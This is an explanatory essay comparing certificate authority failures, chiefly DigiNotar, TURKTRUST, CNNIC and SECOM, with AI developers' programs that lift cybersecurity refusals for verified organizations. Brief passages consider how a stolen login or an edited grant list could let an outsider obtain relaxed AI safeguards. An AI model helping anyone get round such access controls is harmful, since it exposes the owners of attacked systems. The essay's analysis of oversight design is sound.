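# What certificate authority failures teach about giving organizations elevated access to AI models

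## How browsers rely on certificate authorities, and how AI developers rely on approved organizations

A certificate authority (CA) is a company that checks who controls a website name and signs a certificate for it, a digital file stating that a cryptographic key belongs to that name. Every browser relies on a list of CAs. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser treats the site as genuine because a company on the list has vouched for it, usually one the customer has never heard of. The design dates from the mid-1990s and has failed badly several times since, when a CA, or a partner doing part of its work, issued certificates that the owners of the names had never requested.

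AI developers now run a similar system on a much smaller scale. Their strongest models can find and exploit flaws in software, so developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI block many requests to do this by default and lift some of the blocks for organizations they have verified, which is called elevated access. The developer relies on an approved organization to use a risky capability only where it has the right to, much as a browser maker relies on a CA to check names properly. In both cases, much of the harm from a mistake falls on people who had no part in choosing whom to trust.

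### What a certificate proves

Encryption on the web uses pairs of keys. A website keeps a private key secret and hands out the matching public key, which a browser can use to confirm that the other end of the connection holds the private key. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava explain in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* that the problem is impersonation. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim that the public key belongs to a bank. A certificate links a public key to a name and is signed by someone who is supposed to have checked that they belong together.

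A certificate proves only that a certificate authority (CA) found, at some point, that whoever requested it controlled the domain name in it. The check may be months old, because the rules in force since March 2026 let a CA reuse a completed check for up to 200 days. The check also doesn't show whether the site's operator is honest. A fraudster who registers a misspelled version of a bank's domain name controls that name and can get a valid certificate for it.

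### One connection, from root to website

Suppose the owner of example.com uses Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues free certificates. Let's Encrypt publishes a list of its signing keys, so anyone can follow the certificate chain by name.

The browser asks for https://example.com, and the server sends back its certificate along with a few others. The website's certificate is signed with a key called YR1. The browser checks that signature with YR1's public key, which it finds in YR1's own certificate. This is an intermediate certificate, which lets its holder sign further certificates in the CA's name. YR1's certificate is signed with a key called Root YR, which Let's Encrypt generated in September 2025 and which the major browsers do not yet have on their lists. So the server also sends a certificate for Root YR, signed with ISRG Root X1, a key from 2015 that is on the browser's list.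 The chain stops there, because a root certificate is signed only with its own key and no higher certificate could confirm it.

The browser also checks that the name in the website's certificate matches the address and that the certificate is within its validity dates. Chrome looks for evidence that the certificate appears in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. The server shows that it holds the private key, and the encrypted connection begins.

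The extra links protect the root keys, which Let's Encrypt keeps offline while it uses intermediate keys for daily signing. If a thief copied YR1's key, Let's Encrypt could retire YR1 and sign with another intermediate, without changing the root on the browser's list. But the extra links also put signing power in more than one place. Anyone who holds the key to an unrestricted intermediate certificate can produce website certificates that browsers accept, even if they aren't the company on the list.

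### How a CA checks control of a name

Most certificates depend on a test that software can run without a human on either side. In Let's Encrypt's *How It Works*, a program on the website's server requests a challenge from the CA, which it must complete to show that it controls example.com. The most common challenge, according to Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types*, is to place a file containing a one-time code at a set address on the site. Another is to put a code in the site's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of names, which also allows a certificate covering every name under example.com. The CA then fetches the file or looks up the entry, and if the code is right, the program can send in a public key and get back a signed certificate.

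The CA's check happens before the site has a certificate, so it has to travel over an unprotected connection, and an attacker who can divert traffic between the CA and the website could answer in the owner's place. Let's Encrypt runs the check from several points on the network at once, since diverting traffic from all of them is much harder. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the industry's rulebook, has required CAs to do this since March 2025 for the methods at risk. It also lists every permitted way of checking a name. It no longer allows fax, postal mail, or a catch-all entry headed "Any Other Method", and CAs must stop using email to an address such as admin@example.com by March 2028.

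Some certificates name a company as well as a website. For these, the CA must also confirm that the company exists at its stated address, using a government register, a reliable database, a site visit, or a letter from someone like a lawyer or an accountant. This takes longer, and a CA may delegate it to a registration authority (RA), an outside partner that checks identities for the CA. Since August 2017, the Forum has not allowed CAs to delegate the check on the domain name.

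### Why any CA can sign for any name

A browser checks whether the chain of signatures on a website's certificate leads to any root on its list. It doesn't check whether the CA at the top of the chain is the one the website's owner actually uses. If example.com has bought certificates from one CA for twenty years and a different CA on the list signs one tomorrow, the new chain is just as valid. Google's *How the Chrome Root Program Keeps Users Safe* (2023) concludes that every CA added to the list is one more place to attack, and that the whole system is only as safe as its weakest member.

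Domain owners can partly protect themselves by publishing a DNS record that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for their domain. Since September 2017, every CA has had to check this record before signing a certificate. Browsers do not check it, so the record guards against an honest CA's mistake but does little against an intruder who has taken over a CA's signing system. A CA can also restrict an intermediate certificate to certain names, but the root certificates on a browser's list normally have no such limits.

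### The parties, and who bears the harm

The signatures in a chain show who authorized whom, but the reasons a browser should accept ISRG Root X1 are institutional. Unmitigated Risk's *From Chains to Trees*, a blog post on the web's certificate system, separates the graph of signatures from the hierarchy of accountability and says that nearly every interesting failure occurs where the two don't match.

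CAs ultimately answer to root programs, the teams at browser and operating system makers that decide which CAs their software trusts and on what terms. Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and Google each run one. Mozilla ships its list inside Firefox so that the browser can verify websites without asking the user anything. Google puts applicants through a public discussion, where outsiders can raise concerns, and requires them to show that their value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including them. Google is also reducing the number of root certificates it has already accepted. Under its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8*, each CA owner may keep at most two on the list from September 2027, with some room for exceptions.

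CAs and browser makers write their common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. Its Baseline Requirements first took effect in July 2012, but they bind CAs only when browser makers adopt and enforce them. Google and Mozilla both require CAs to follow the requirements to stay on their lists of trusted CAs. Google's policy also holds a CA responsible for the companies it lets sign certificates under its root and for any outside partner that does checks for it.

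Root programs cannot inspect every CA themselves, so they rely on auditors. The CA must obtain the audit, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Audit Criteria* require a qualified auditor working under a recognized scheme such as WebTrust or its European counterpart from ETSI. Mozilla requires audits at least yearly and without gaps, from the day a CA generates a key until the day Mozilla stops trusting that key. Mozilla complains in *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* that ordinary audit reports give "only limited visibility" into the controls and tests behind their conclusions. For audit periods that begin in July 2027 or later, CAs will also have to commission a more detailed report, which Mozilla can demand to see but the public cannot.

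Website owners and users carry most of the risk. Misissuance is when a CA signs a certificate that the rules forbid, especially one that the domain's owner did not authorize. That owner may never have dealt with the CA and has no contract with it. A visitor who lands on an impostor's server sees no warning, because the browser accepts the certificate as valid. Google cites the example of the 2011 attack on web users in Iran, which followed a break-in at a single CA.

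Users can delete a CA's root from their own list, but Grindal and colleagues, citing earlier work by Specter, point out that CAs sign for one another so often that no user can reliably shut one out. For example, another CA, IdenTrust, signed Let's Encrypt's first intermediates, so a user who rejected Let's Encrypt's own root in those years would still have accepted its certificates through IdenTrust's. A bad CA therefore harms every website and every browser that accepts it, while the CA itself loses little unless a root program decides to act.

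### Elevated access to AI models

AI developers try to stop their models from helping with attacks by training them to refuse and by running classifiers, automated filters that look for dangerous content and block it. Both methods are imprecise in computer security, where a criminal and a tester hired to break into a client's network may both ask for working attack code. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is for such testers. The company's models will review code or patch known flaws for anyone, but they may block a request to prove that a flaw is exploitable or to carry out an authorized break-in.

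An organization that wants such blocks lifted applies to the developer, proves its identity, describes its security work and accepts the program's terms. If the developer agrees, the organization receives a grant, meaning one approval at one tier, and each tier has its own permitted uses and entry requirements. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email of September 2 to one customer, Anthropic said it would no longer block activities such as basic penetration testing and bug hunting by default for a single account. OpenAI offers "reduced refusals" on certain models to organizations in its Daybreak program and leaves its standard safeguards on for everyone else. Neither company removes every safeguard, and Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data at every tier. OpenAI's principle, set out in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem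 that protects us all* (2026), is that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

This is delegated trust because the developer cannot see the most important fact, which is whether a system's owner agreed to a break-in. That agreement determines whether the break-in is a crime, and it is usually in a contract outside the conversation with the model. So the developer checks the organization, then relies on it to pick the right staff, guard its accounts, and attack only what it has permission to attack. Part of the initial check also relies on attestation, in which the organization signs a statement that it meets a requirement, without outside inspection. Anthropic lets some approved organizations use their access in services for customers, after a separate approval, while OpenAI bars customer use under Daybreak Trusted Access and points such businesses to a partner program.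 An approved organization's carelessness harms the owner of whatever system an intruder breaks into, much as a CA's failure harms a website owner who never chose that CA. The roles do not match exactly, since an AI developer both decides whom to trust and verifies identities, while on the web root programs do the first and CAs do the second.

### Zeltser's claim

The web's certificate system began with very little protection against its own CAs. Lenny Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* lists the original design's assumptions: CAs would not issue certificates fraudulently, browsers would reject compromised certificates that had been canceled, and the list of trusted roots would stay stable. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive and a fellow of the SANS Institute, a security training body, argues that a decade of failures broke these assumptions and that the system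 survived because browser makers and CAs responded with structural fixes. He groups the fixes under observability (outsiders can see which certificates a CA has issued), short-lived credentials (certificates expire soon enough to limit the damage from a bad one) and active enforcement (browsers drop CAs that misbehave).

Zeltser's larger claim is that the same measures "strengthen any delegated-trust system", including software signing, package repositories and third-party APIs. Elevated access to AI models is not on his list, but the claim ought to cover it. He also gives a question for each measure, and these are easy to adapt to an access program. Can the developer see every person and product that an approved organization has let in over the last 30 days? Would a login stolen today expire before the thief did any damage? Can the developer impose consequences on an approved organization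 that breaks the terms?

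## DigiNotar, 2011: a breached authority that did not know what it had issued

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and signed at least 531 certificates without the company's approval. Someone then used one of them, which covered every name under google.com, to impersonate Google to web users in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in after about a month, canceled the bad certificates it could find and kept quiet about the breach. It missed the Google certificate because the intruder had removed the record of it.

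DigiNotar was a small company on the web, but the Dutch state depended on it. It began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries, and by 2011 it belonged to VASCO, an American security company. It sold certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures, and for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate system. The major browsers trusted its root certificate, so they accepted a certificate it signed for google.com as readily as one for a Dutch town hall.

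Most of what is known comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm that DigiNotar hired on August 30. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), by Fox-IT's chief executive, presented a week's findings on September 5. A year later, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reported the full investigation, based on disk images of 265 systems. The two accounts differ in a few places, and the later one is usually more reliable.

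### From the break-in to the bankruptcy

The intruder entered on June 17 through two public web servers running outdated software with known flaws. A file on one of them held the password to a database on the office network, which the intruder probably accessed next. The CA servers were in a separate part of the network with no direct link to the internet, but the intruder reached them on July 1 by tunneling through machines they already controlled. All eight CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's login gave access to all of them, and Prins judged its password easy to brute-force.

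DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a separate device that does the signing. An employee had to insert a smartcard and type a PIN to activate a key, so controlling a server should not have been enough to sign anything. But several of the keys also signed lists of revoked certificates, which the software produced automatically at regular intervals. Those keys stayed active all the time, and anyone who controlled the server could use them.

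The intruder spent the first days of July experimenting with the CA software, mostly without success. He or she issued the first rogue certificate, for google.com, shortly after 1 p.m. on July 10, and by midnight there were 283. Two bursts of 124 each, on July 18 and July 20, brought the total to 531.

DigiNotar discovered the problem on July 19, when its staff repaired an automated check that had stopped working. The check compared the certificates its servers had issued with the back office's records, and the two did not match. By July 27 the company had revoked 332 certificates in three rounds, and an outside security firm had investigated. On July 28 DigiNotar learned that someone in Iran had been checking the status of a rogue certificate, but it still gave no public warning. VASCO later said that an external audit had found no fraudulent certificate left to revoke, in a statement reproduced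 in a comment under *Fraudulent \*.google.com Certificate* (Nightingale, 2011).

The large-scale attack in Iran began on August 4, a week after DigiNotar thought it had contained the breach. It came to light on August 28, when an Iranian Gmail user posted a Chrome warning on Google's support forum. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites, so it rejected a certificate that passed all the standard checks. The Dutch government's computer emergency team, GOVCERT, contacted DigiNotar the next day, and the company revoked the certificate at 19:09 that evening, while the attack was still spreading. (Prins gives July 29 for the revocation in one passage and August 29 in others. The server logs support August.) The revocation came 73 days after the break-in and 41 days after DigiNotar discovered it.

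The Dutch state took over DigiNotar's operations on September 3. The company filed for bankruptcy on September 19, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day.

### How many people the attack reached

The usual figure of 300,000 victims, over 99% of them in Iran, comes from DigiNotar's logs of certificate checks. When a browser opens an encrypted site, it can use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with the CA that the certificate is still valid. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to a server run by the CA, called an OCSP responder, which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". When a victim's browser checked the fake Google certificate, DigiNotar's responder logged the serial number, the time and the internet address that sent the request.

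Between July 30 and August 29, Fox-IT counted 654,313 "good" answers from the responder for that one certificate, sent to 298,140 different addresses. Prins traced more than 99% of the addresses to Iran, using a database that matches addresses to countries. Hoogstraaten and colleagues lowered the share to 95%, but of requests rather than addresses. They also mention roughly 6,000 addresses outside Iran, which would be about 2% of the total. The foreign addresses they sampled were mainly proxies, VPN servers and exit points of the Tor anonymity network, so many of the people behind them may have been in Iran too.

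The number of addresses may differ from the number of people, because a whole office can share one address, and one phone or laptop can use several in a month. Old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 never sent OCSP requests, so their users are missing from the logs. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds that attackers could have blocked or faked the requests. Shostack + Friends' *Diginotar Quantitative Analysis ("Black Tulip")* links to an analysis of these biases by Cem Paya. The logs are good evidence that the attack was very large and aimed at Iran, but much weaker evidence of how many people it affected.

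The attacker could have captured a victim's password or login cookie, a small file that keeps a user signed in, and used it to read the whole mailbox, not just the intercepted emails. The attacker could then have reset the victim's Facebook and Twitter passwords. Prins advised everyone in Iran to log out and back in, and preferably to change their passwords.

### Why DigiNotar could not cancel the certificates one by one

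To revoke a certificate, a CA needs its serial number. DigiNotar's CA software logged the name on each certificate it signed, but not the serial number. The serial numbers were in a database on the same server, where the intruder had full administrator rights and had deleted records. Fox-IT could match 333 of the 531 log entries to a certificate, one of them only because a Gmail user had posted it online. The log proved that the other 198 certificates existed, but DigiNotar could not revoke them without their serial numbers.

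Fox-IT also recovered 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Of these, 203 were on the server that had produced the 198 missing certificates, so many of them probably belong to those certificates, though software errors or abandoned requests could also have left unmatched numbers. DigiNotar revoked all of them as a precaution. The remaining 33 were on three other servers, where the logs showed no rogue certificates.

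None of this could show that the list was complete. The logging service ran on the CA servers, so an intruder who controlled a server could edit its log, and a clean log did not prove that the server had issued no rogue certificates. On July 2 the log of the server for government certificates had an eight-hour gap. Fox-IT had also identified the 531 rogue certificates by their conspicuous names, such as www.cia.gov, so it might have missed one in the name of an ordinary Dutch business.

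The CA software may have been able to produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in its key. DigiNotar could not have revoked the copy without also revoking the genuine one. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers, including those dated before the break-in.

They made an exception for the keys used in retail card payments, because the smartcard for those keys had reportedly sat in a vault throughout the break-in, so the intruder could not have signed with them. A paper logbook showing when employees used the other smartcards might have ruled out misuse of more keys, but DigiNotar had none.

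### Rejecting whatever is not on record

DigiNotar's OCSP responder returned "good" to victims' browsers for the fake Google certificate, even though the company had no record of issuing it. This was normal for such a server, which returned "revoked" only for certificates that the CA had canceled. During a mailing-list discussion that September, Gervase Markham of Mozilla looked up the standard and was dismayed to find that "good" does not necessarily mean the certificate was ever issued (Markham, 2011, *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*).

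On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule. The responder now checked every requested serial number against the back office's records and answered "revoked" if the number was not there. This canceled all the unrecorded certificates without anyone having to find them first. Much the same check had exposed the break-in on July 19.

The security researcher Peter Gutmann, whom Weimer (2011) quotes in the same discussion, argued that checking against a list of valid certificates would have prevented the problem from the start. Stradling (2011), who worked for the CA Comodo, proposed a general rule that a responder must never answer "good" for a serial number the CA does not know it has issued.

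Under the new rule, a rogue certificate that copied a genuine serial number would still pass. The rule also relied on the back office's records, and Fox-IT's list of compromised systems includes a database server for the application that stored customers' requests. And it protected only people whose browsers checked a certificate's status and acted on the result, which many browsers did not do.

An AI developer could more simply refuse any access that is not on its list of grants, because its own systems decide whether to relax the safety blocks on each request. But it would have the same weak point, because an intruder who could edit the list could add a grant.

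### Why browsers rejected the whole company

Google had told Mozilla about one fraudulent certificate. DigiNotar later admitted to more than 200, and then it emerged that the intruder had signed others without proper logging. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives two reasons for dropping the company entirely: Mozilla could not block certificates it could not list, and attackers were already using fraudulent certificates. Mozilla was also angry that DigiNotar had known for six weeks without warning it, even though some of the certificates were for Mozilla's own Firefox add-ons site.

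Comodo had suffered a similar attack that March, but Mozilla kept it on its list of trusted authorities. Comodo had detected and contained the breach and reported it immediately, so Mozilla could block the bad certificates individually. Comodo's size may also have protected it. ENISA put its market share at roughly a quarter and noted that such a CA could be considered too large to fail. DigiNotar was not protected by its size, and its conduct made it easy for Mozilla to decide to remove it.

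One of the Mozilla readers who objected commented that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and that many innocent customers held DigiNotar certificates. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that no CA has a right to be in Firefox, and that keeping DigiNotar would put far more people at risk than removing it. I find his answer hard to dispute in this case because nobody could offer a narrower remedy that worked.

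Removing DigiNotar also took more than one attempt. Mozilla's first update deleted the root, but another CA's signature could still have made DigiNotar's certificates valid, so Mozilla issued a second update on September 6 that blocked the root and several intermediates. Microsoft removed the root from its online list of trusted roots on August 29, but some Windows machines kept a stored copy of the old list for up to seven days. Microsoft's *Protecting yourself from attacks that leverage fraudulent DigiNotar digital certificates* (2011) warned that attacks on those machines might succeed until September 5.

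### What the auditors had certified

DigiNotar had passed its audits. According to ENISA, an independent auditor checked the company every year against ETSI's standard for CAs. Until shortly before ENISA wrote its account, DigiNotar's website displayed a report confirming that its management system met that standard and the rules for extended validation certificates, which require stricter identity checks. The last audit report was from March 2011, three months before the break-in.

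Fox-IT found no antivirus protection on the servers it examined, no secure central logging, unpatched public web servers and a weak administrator password. Physical security was much better. Staff had to pass through a series of locked doors, a hand scanner and a PIN check to reach the CA servers, but these controls did not stop the intruder, who got in over the network.

A contributor to the Dutch trade magazine Computable (2011) examined five of Fox-IT's findings, concluded that all were violations of the ETSI standard, and argued that the annual audit should have caught them. The writer did not blame the auditor, PwC, because DigiNotar was responsible for meeting the standard. Fox-IT's findings describe the systems in late summer, so they cannot prove what an auditor would have seen in March. But some of the neglect was old. The Finnish security company F-Secure found that pages hackers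 had defaced on DigiNotar's website in May 2009 were still online in August 2011.

The Dutch government's audit service later examined how the state had supervised the company. Dirkx (2012), in *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, found that every government body involved had relied on the auditor. A full audit happened only once every three years, with partial checks in between, and always with notice. Some auditors mainly reviewed management procedures while others tested the technology, and supervisors gave little weight to the difference. The telecoms regulator normally requested the audit report around August and had not yet asked for the one from March.

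### How the Dutch state slowed the removal

Dutch public bodies used DigiNotar's certificates for services such as citizens' logins, vehicle registration and property records. If browsers and other software stopped accepting the certificates overnight, those services would fail. DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) relayed a newspaper report that most government websites had come close to shutting down.

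The government first asked Mozilla to keep trusting the certificates that DigiNotar issued under the state's own root. GOVCERT believed that DigiNotar produced them separately and that the intruder had not touched them. Mozilla agreed and exempted them in its first update. On September 2, Fox-IT found that the intruder had also breached the server that issued them. The government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption in its September 6 update. For about a week, Firefox users everywhere had trusted part of a compromised CA because one of its largest customers had vouched for it. Fox-IT never found proof of a rogue government certificate, although two of the unexplained serial numbers came from that server.

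Microsoft made a different concession. It prepared an update that would block every DigiNotar certificate, but Forstrom (2011) announced in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* that the Netherlands would get it a week later than everyone else, "at the explicit request of the Dutch government". Dutch users could still install it by hand. The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, explained in CIO that an immediate withdrawal could block automated exchanges between government computers, whose certificates would take longer to replace than those on websites.

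In a Mozilla bug report titled *Dutch govt and diginotar refuse to revoke compromised CA certs via OCSP*, the user ebosman accused the government of putting Dutch computer systems ahead of the safety of Iranians. ebosman later conceded that some of the complaint rested on false assumptions, after learning that DigiNotar's responder now rejected certificates it had no record of. Microsoft's delay also applied only in the Netherlands, so it left Dutch users exposed for longer, not Iranian ones.

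The state needed the extra time partly because it did not know which certificates it had to replace. Dirkx found that nobody had an overview of how many DigiNotar certificates each public body held, which processes used them, or what would happen if they became unsafe. Officials began asking agencies for this information during the first week of the crisis. Dirkx still judged that the government acted quickly and well once the break-in became public.

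DigiNotar's government certificates were not all revoked until September 28, eight days after the bankruptcy, and most of its remaining public certificates were revoked on November 1. Even then, the Dutch tax administration kept using some of its DigiNotar certificates, after adding other security measures and accepting the remaining risk.

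## TURKTRUST and CNNIC, 2011–2015: signing power passed to outsiders

TURKTRUST, a Turkish CA, and CNNIC, a Chinese one, gave their own customers the ability to sign certificates for other people's websites, which DigiNotar's intruder had to break in to get. TURKTRUST did so by mistake in 2011 and CNNIC on purpose in 2015. Each time, a customer installed its signing certificate in a firewall, and the firewall forged a certificate for Google.

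The customers held unconstrained intermediate certificates, which let them sign for any name on the web. Stephen Schultze's *Turktrust Certificate Authority Errors Demonstrate The Risk of "Subordinate" Certificates*, from Princeton CITP, compared such a certificate to a "skeleton key" to the internet. Because the holder signs on its own equipment, the CA never has a record of what was signed, whereas DigiNotar lost track of what its own servers had signed.

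### How a firewall comes to forge certificates

Some companies inspect their employees' encrypted traffic with an interception proxy, a device between the office and the internet. When an employee opens a website, the proxy impersonates that site, reads the traffic and passes it on over a second connection. To impersonate the site, it signs a certificate in the site's name as the employee connects.

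Google's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (Langley, 2015) explains that this normally works only on computers the company has set up to trust the proxy. If the proxy holds an unconstrained intermediate, any browser on the network, including one on a visitor's phone, accepts the forged certificates without any setup.

If someone steals the key, the danger extends beyond the office, as Coates warned in *Revoking Trust in Two TurkTrust Certificates* (2013).

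### TURKTRUST's mistake

TURKTRUST gave its account in *Turktrust SubCA abuse and MITM'ing* (Schultze, 2013), a thread on Mozilla's mailing list. Its software used templates called profiles to decide what kind of certificate to produce. In mid-2011 its staff copied the profiles to a test system and added two that produced intermediate certificates. They later copied the test system's profiles back to the live system by mistake. On August 8, 2011, the live system used the two test profiles for customers who had ordered ordinary website certificates.

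Two days later another order failed because the test set lacked a profile the order needed. The staff restored the correct set but did not look for certificates that the test set had already produced. John Wilander, a participant in the thread, called that check an obvious step for a professional CA. TURKTRUST did not know what it had issued, but the failed order gave it a good chance to find out within two days.

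One customer had its certificate revoked before using it. The other was EGO, which runs Ankara's bus and gas services. It used its certificate on a webmail server for more than a year, then moved it to a new Check Point firewall in December 2012 and turned on interception.

Chrome exposed the forgery through key pinning, which compares certificates for certain sites with a built-in list of permitted keys. The same check had caught the DigiNotar attack. Google detected the forged certificate on December 24, sixteen months after TURKTRUST's mistake. TURKTRUST first dated the forgery to December 6, then changed the date to December 21 after speaking to EGO and the firewall's supplier. The forged certificate is dated December 6, but the firewall had copied most of its details from Google's real one, perhaps including the date.

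Most of the evidence suggests that EGO was monitoring its own staff. TURKTRUST reported that almost 96% of the status checks on the intermediate came from EGO's domain. The forged certificate itself contained no address for status checks, so TURKTRUST had no direct record of who had received it. It is unclear how much EGO's administrators understood. Another participant, Ned Ulbricht, pointed out that Check Point's instructions require an administrator to import a CA certificate deliberately. Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) says nobody established whether EGO knew what it had or was just lucky.

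The sanctions against TURKTRUST were light. Google and Mozilla blocked both intermediates. Google also decided to stop showing Extended Validation status, which marks a stricter identity check, for TURKTRUST's certificates, according to its announcement, reproduced in Muffett's *Enhancing digital certificate security*. Mozilla held back a new TURKTRUST root for about five months while TURKTRUST went through an extra audit. TURKTRUST's two older roots stayed in Firefox, including the one that had signed the bad certificates.

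Removing them would have hurt people who had done nothing wrong. In a comment under Google's *Enhancing digital certificate security* (2013), a reader named Collin noted that sanctions left Iranian and Syrian websites with very few CAs willing to serve them. TURKTRUST was one, and Collin feared that removing it would push many sites to an Iranian CA that browsers did not trust.

### CNNIC's decision

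CNNIC, the China Internet Network Information Center, was a nonprofit under China's internet regulator. In early 2015 it agreed to let an Egyptian company, Mideast Communication Systems (MCS Holdings), try out signing certificates under its root. On March 19 CNNIC signed a test intermediate for MCS that expired on April 3. (Mozilla's analysis gives its lifetime as 23 days, but the dates in the certificate make it 15.)

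The only safeguard was a contract that limited MCS to signing for domains it had registered. MCS had no documented procedures for running a CA and had not been audited. By its own account, CNNIC gave it no guidance on protecting the key. MCS put the key in what it considered its most secure machine, a firewall that could intercept traffic. Someone at MCS then browsed the web through the firewall, which forged certificates for the sites they visited.

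Google learned of the forgeries on March 20, one day after CNNIC signed the intermediate. Chrome would have rejected the fake Google certificates because of pinning, but Langley thought forged certificates for other sites probably existed too. CNNIC revoked the intermediate on March 22. Neither Google nor CNNIC believed the forged certificates had been used outside MCS's test network, so the harm was probably very small.

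CNNIC's position was much worse than TURKTRUST's because it had known the rules. In February 2012 Mozilla warned every CA that it might remove a CA's roots if an outsider used one of its intermediates for interception. CNNIC answered that it had never issued an intermediate to a third party. In 2013 it acknowledged in writing that knowingly misissuing certificates could lead to the removal of all its roots. In May 2014 it confirmed that it had either disclosed or restricted all its intermediates. Its published practices did not provide for giving intermediates to outsiders.

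CNNIC argued that a contract was enough for a test, and that it had planned to update its practices at its next audit, in April. It also denied, in its *Clarification on some media's claim* (2015), issuing any certificate for an interception attack. Nobody had shown otherwise, but Mozilla objected that CNNIC had given MCS the means to issue one.

Mozilla first considered limiting CNNIC to certain domains, a plan it put to its mailing list in *Consequences of mis-issuance under CNNIC* (Barnes, 2015). It settled on a harsher measure, under which Firefox would reject any CNNIC certificate dated April 1, 2015, or later until CNNIC successfully reapplied. Websites could keep using their existing certificates. Because CNNIC set the dates itself and could have backdated new certificates, Mozilla asked it for a complete list of valid certificates, which Mozilla would publish. Google dropped CNNIC's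 roots altogether, with a temporary exception for existing certificates.

### Was the difference in treatment fair?

Richard Wang of WoSign, another Chinese CA, objected that Comodo and TURKTRUST had also wrongly signed certificates for Google and had kept their roots (Wang (2015)). Wang dropped the objection after reading Mozilla's analysis, which compares CNNIC's conduct with earlier cases.

The Trustwave case is the most awkward of these for Mozilla, which took no specific action after the commercial CA admitted in 2012 that it had knowingly given a company intermediates for intercepting traffic. That was worse in intent than anything CNNIC did, but Mozilla warned all CAs afterward, so CNNIC had notice that Trustwave had lacked. In 2013 ANSSI, the French government's CA, revoked an intermediate after another part of the same organization had used it for interception. Mozilla restricted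 ANSSI's roots to .fr and twelve domains for French overseas territories.

The sanctions therefore depended more on what the CA knew and had promised than on how many people it had harmed. That seems right for a browser maker, which has less reason to believe a CA's next promise after the CA has broken a written one.

### Limits, disclosure and audits

Mozilla already had a rule against what CNNIC did. The rule, fully in force since May 2014, required every intermediate certificate to be either technically constrained, so that it could not harm the wider web, or publicly disclosed and audited.

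The technical limit is a name constraint, a field in the intermediate that lists the domains its holder may sign for. Browsers should reject any certificate issued under the intermediate that names another domain. The holder cannot edit the list without invalidating the CA's signature. CNNIC's contract limited MCS to signing for its own domains, but browsers could not check the contract. If CNNIC had also listed only those domains in a name constraint, the firewall's forged Google certificates would have failed in any browser that enforced the constraint.

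CNNIC didn't use a name constraint because its software could not produce one, as its representative confirmed on the mailing list. Florian Weimer gave a more general reason in the same discussion. A certificate can name a website in two places, an older field called the Common Name and a newer list of alternative names. The technical standard applied constraints only to the list, so a forger could omit it and put google.com in the Common Name. Gervase Markham of Mozilla believed that Firefox checked both fields, but other software might not. He expected that browsers could ignore the Common Name from July 2017, when the last certificates issued before a 2012 rule change would have expired.

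Name constraints suit a company that signs only for its own domains, but they are much less useful to one that sells certificates to the public, because it cannot list its future customers in advance.

The nearest equivalent for AI models would be a grant that names the systems an approved organization may attack. That would be harder to enforce, because a browser can check which website it is connecting to, while a developer often cannot tell which system a user intends to attack.

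The alternative for intermediates without such limits is to disclose them. Schultze had spent two years pressing Mozilla to make CAs disclose all their intermediates, so that researchers could see who held signing power and users could spot unexpected holders. But disclosure depends on the CA to report its intermediates. In 2014 CNNIC listed three and said it ran all of them itself. Ten months later it signed another for MCS without telling Mozilla.

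Audits can miss such a certificate too. Mozilla pointed out that the rules required only a quarterly sample of one certificate or 3% of those issued, and that the MCS certificate would have expired before CNNIC's next audit. Many auditors might not have reported a problem with an expired certificate even if they had found it. A short lifetime limits how long an outsider can misuse an intermediate, but it also makes a violation easier to overlook.

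### SECOM, 2025–2026

By 2026 Google required CAs to notify it at least three weeks before signing anything that would extend Chrome's trust to an intermediate run by an outside company, and to wait for its approval. SECOM, a Japanese CA, knew this rule and had followed it before. It still extended Chrome's trust to two such intermediates without approval, through a cross-certificate, in which one CA key signs another.

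According to SECOM's *Missing Prior Notification and Approval for a Cross-Certificate*, SECOM signed two intermediates for Japan Registry Services (JPRS), a separate company, under a new root in April 2024. Chrome did not yet trust that root, so SECOM did not need Google's approval. In December 2024 SECOM told Google that it planned to sign the new root with one of its older, trusted roots. Google replied that SECOM owned both roots, so the signature would not extend Chrome's trust to anyone new. SECOM agreed and did not mention the JPRS intermediates. When it signed the cross-certificate on April 9, 2025, Chrome began to accept certificates from both intermediates.

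Google noticed the gap in August 2026, sixteen months later, while reviewing a case about SECOM's certificates. *Notice of Intent to Approve SECOM Trust Systems Co., Ltd. Root Inclusion* (Wilson, 2026) lists the same case number among SECOM's requests to add new roots, so Google probably found the gap only because SECOM had made that request. By then JPRS had issued 53,962 website certificates through the new path.

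SECOM found nothing wrong with those certificates, and it neither revoked them nor told JPRS to stop issuing. The root programs also knew JPRS. Google had approved two other intermediates for it in March 2024, and Mozilla (2026) approved it as an outside operator after a public discussion in February. This was a failure to keep track of who had been trusted, and nobody appears to have been harmed.

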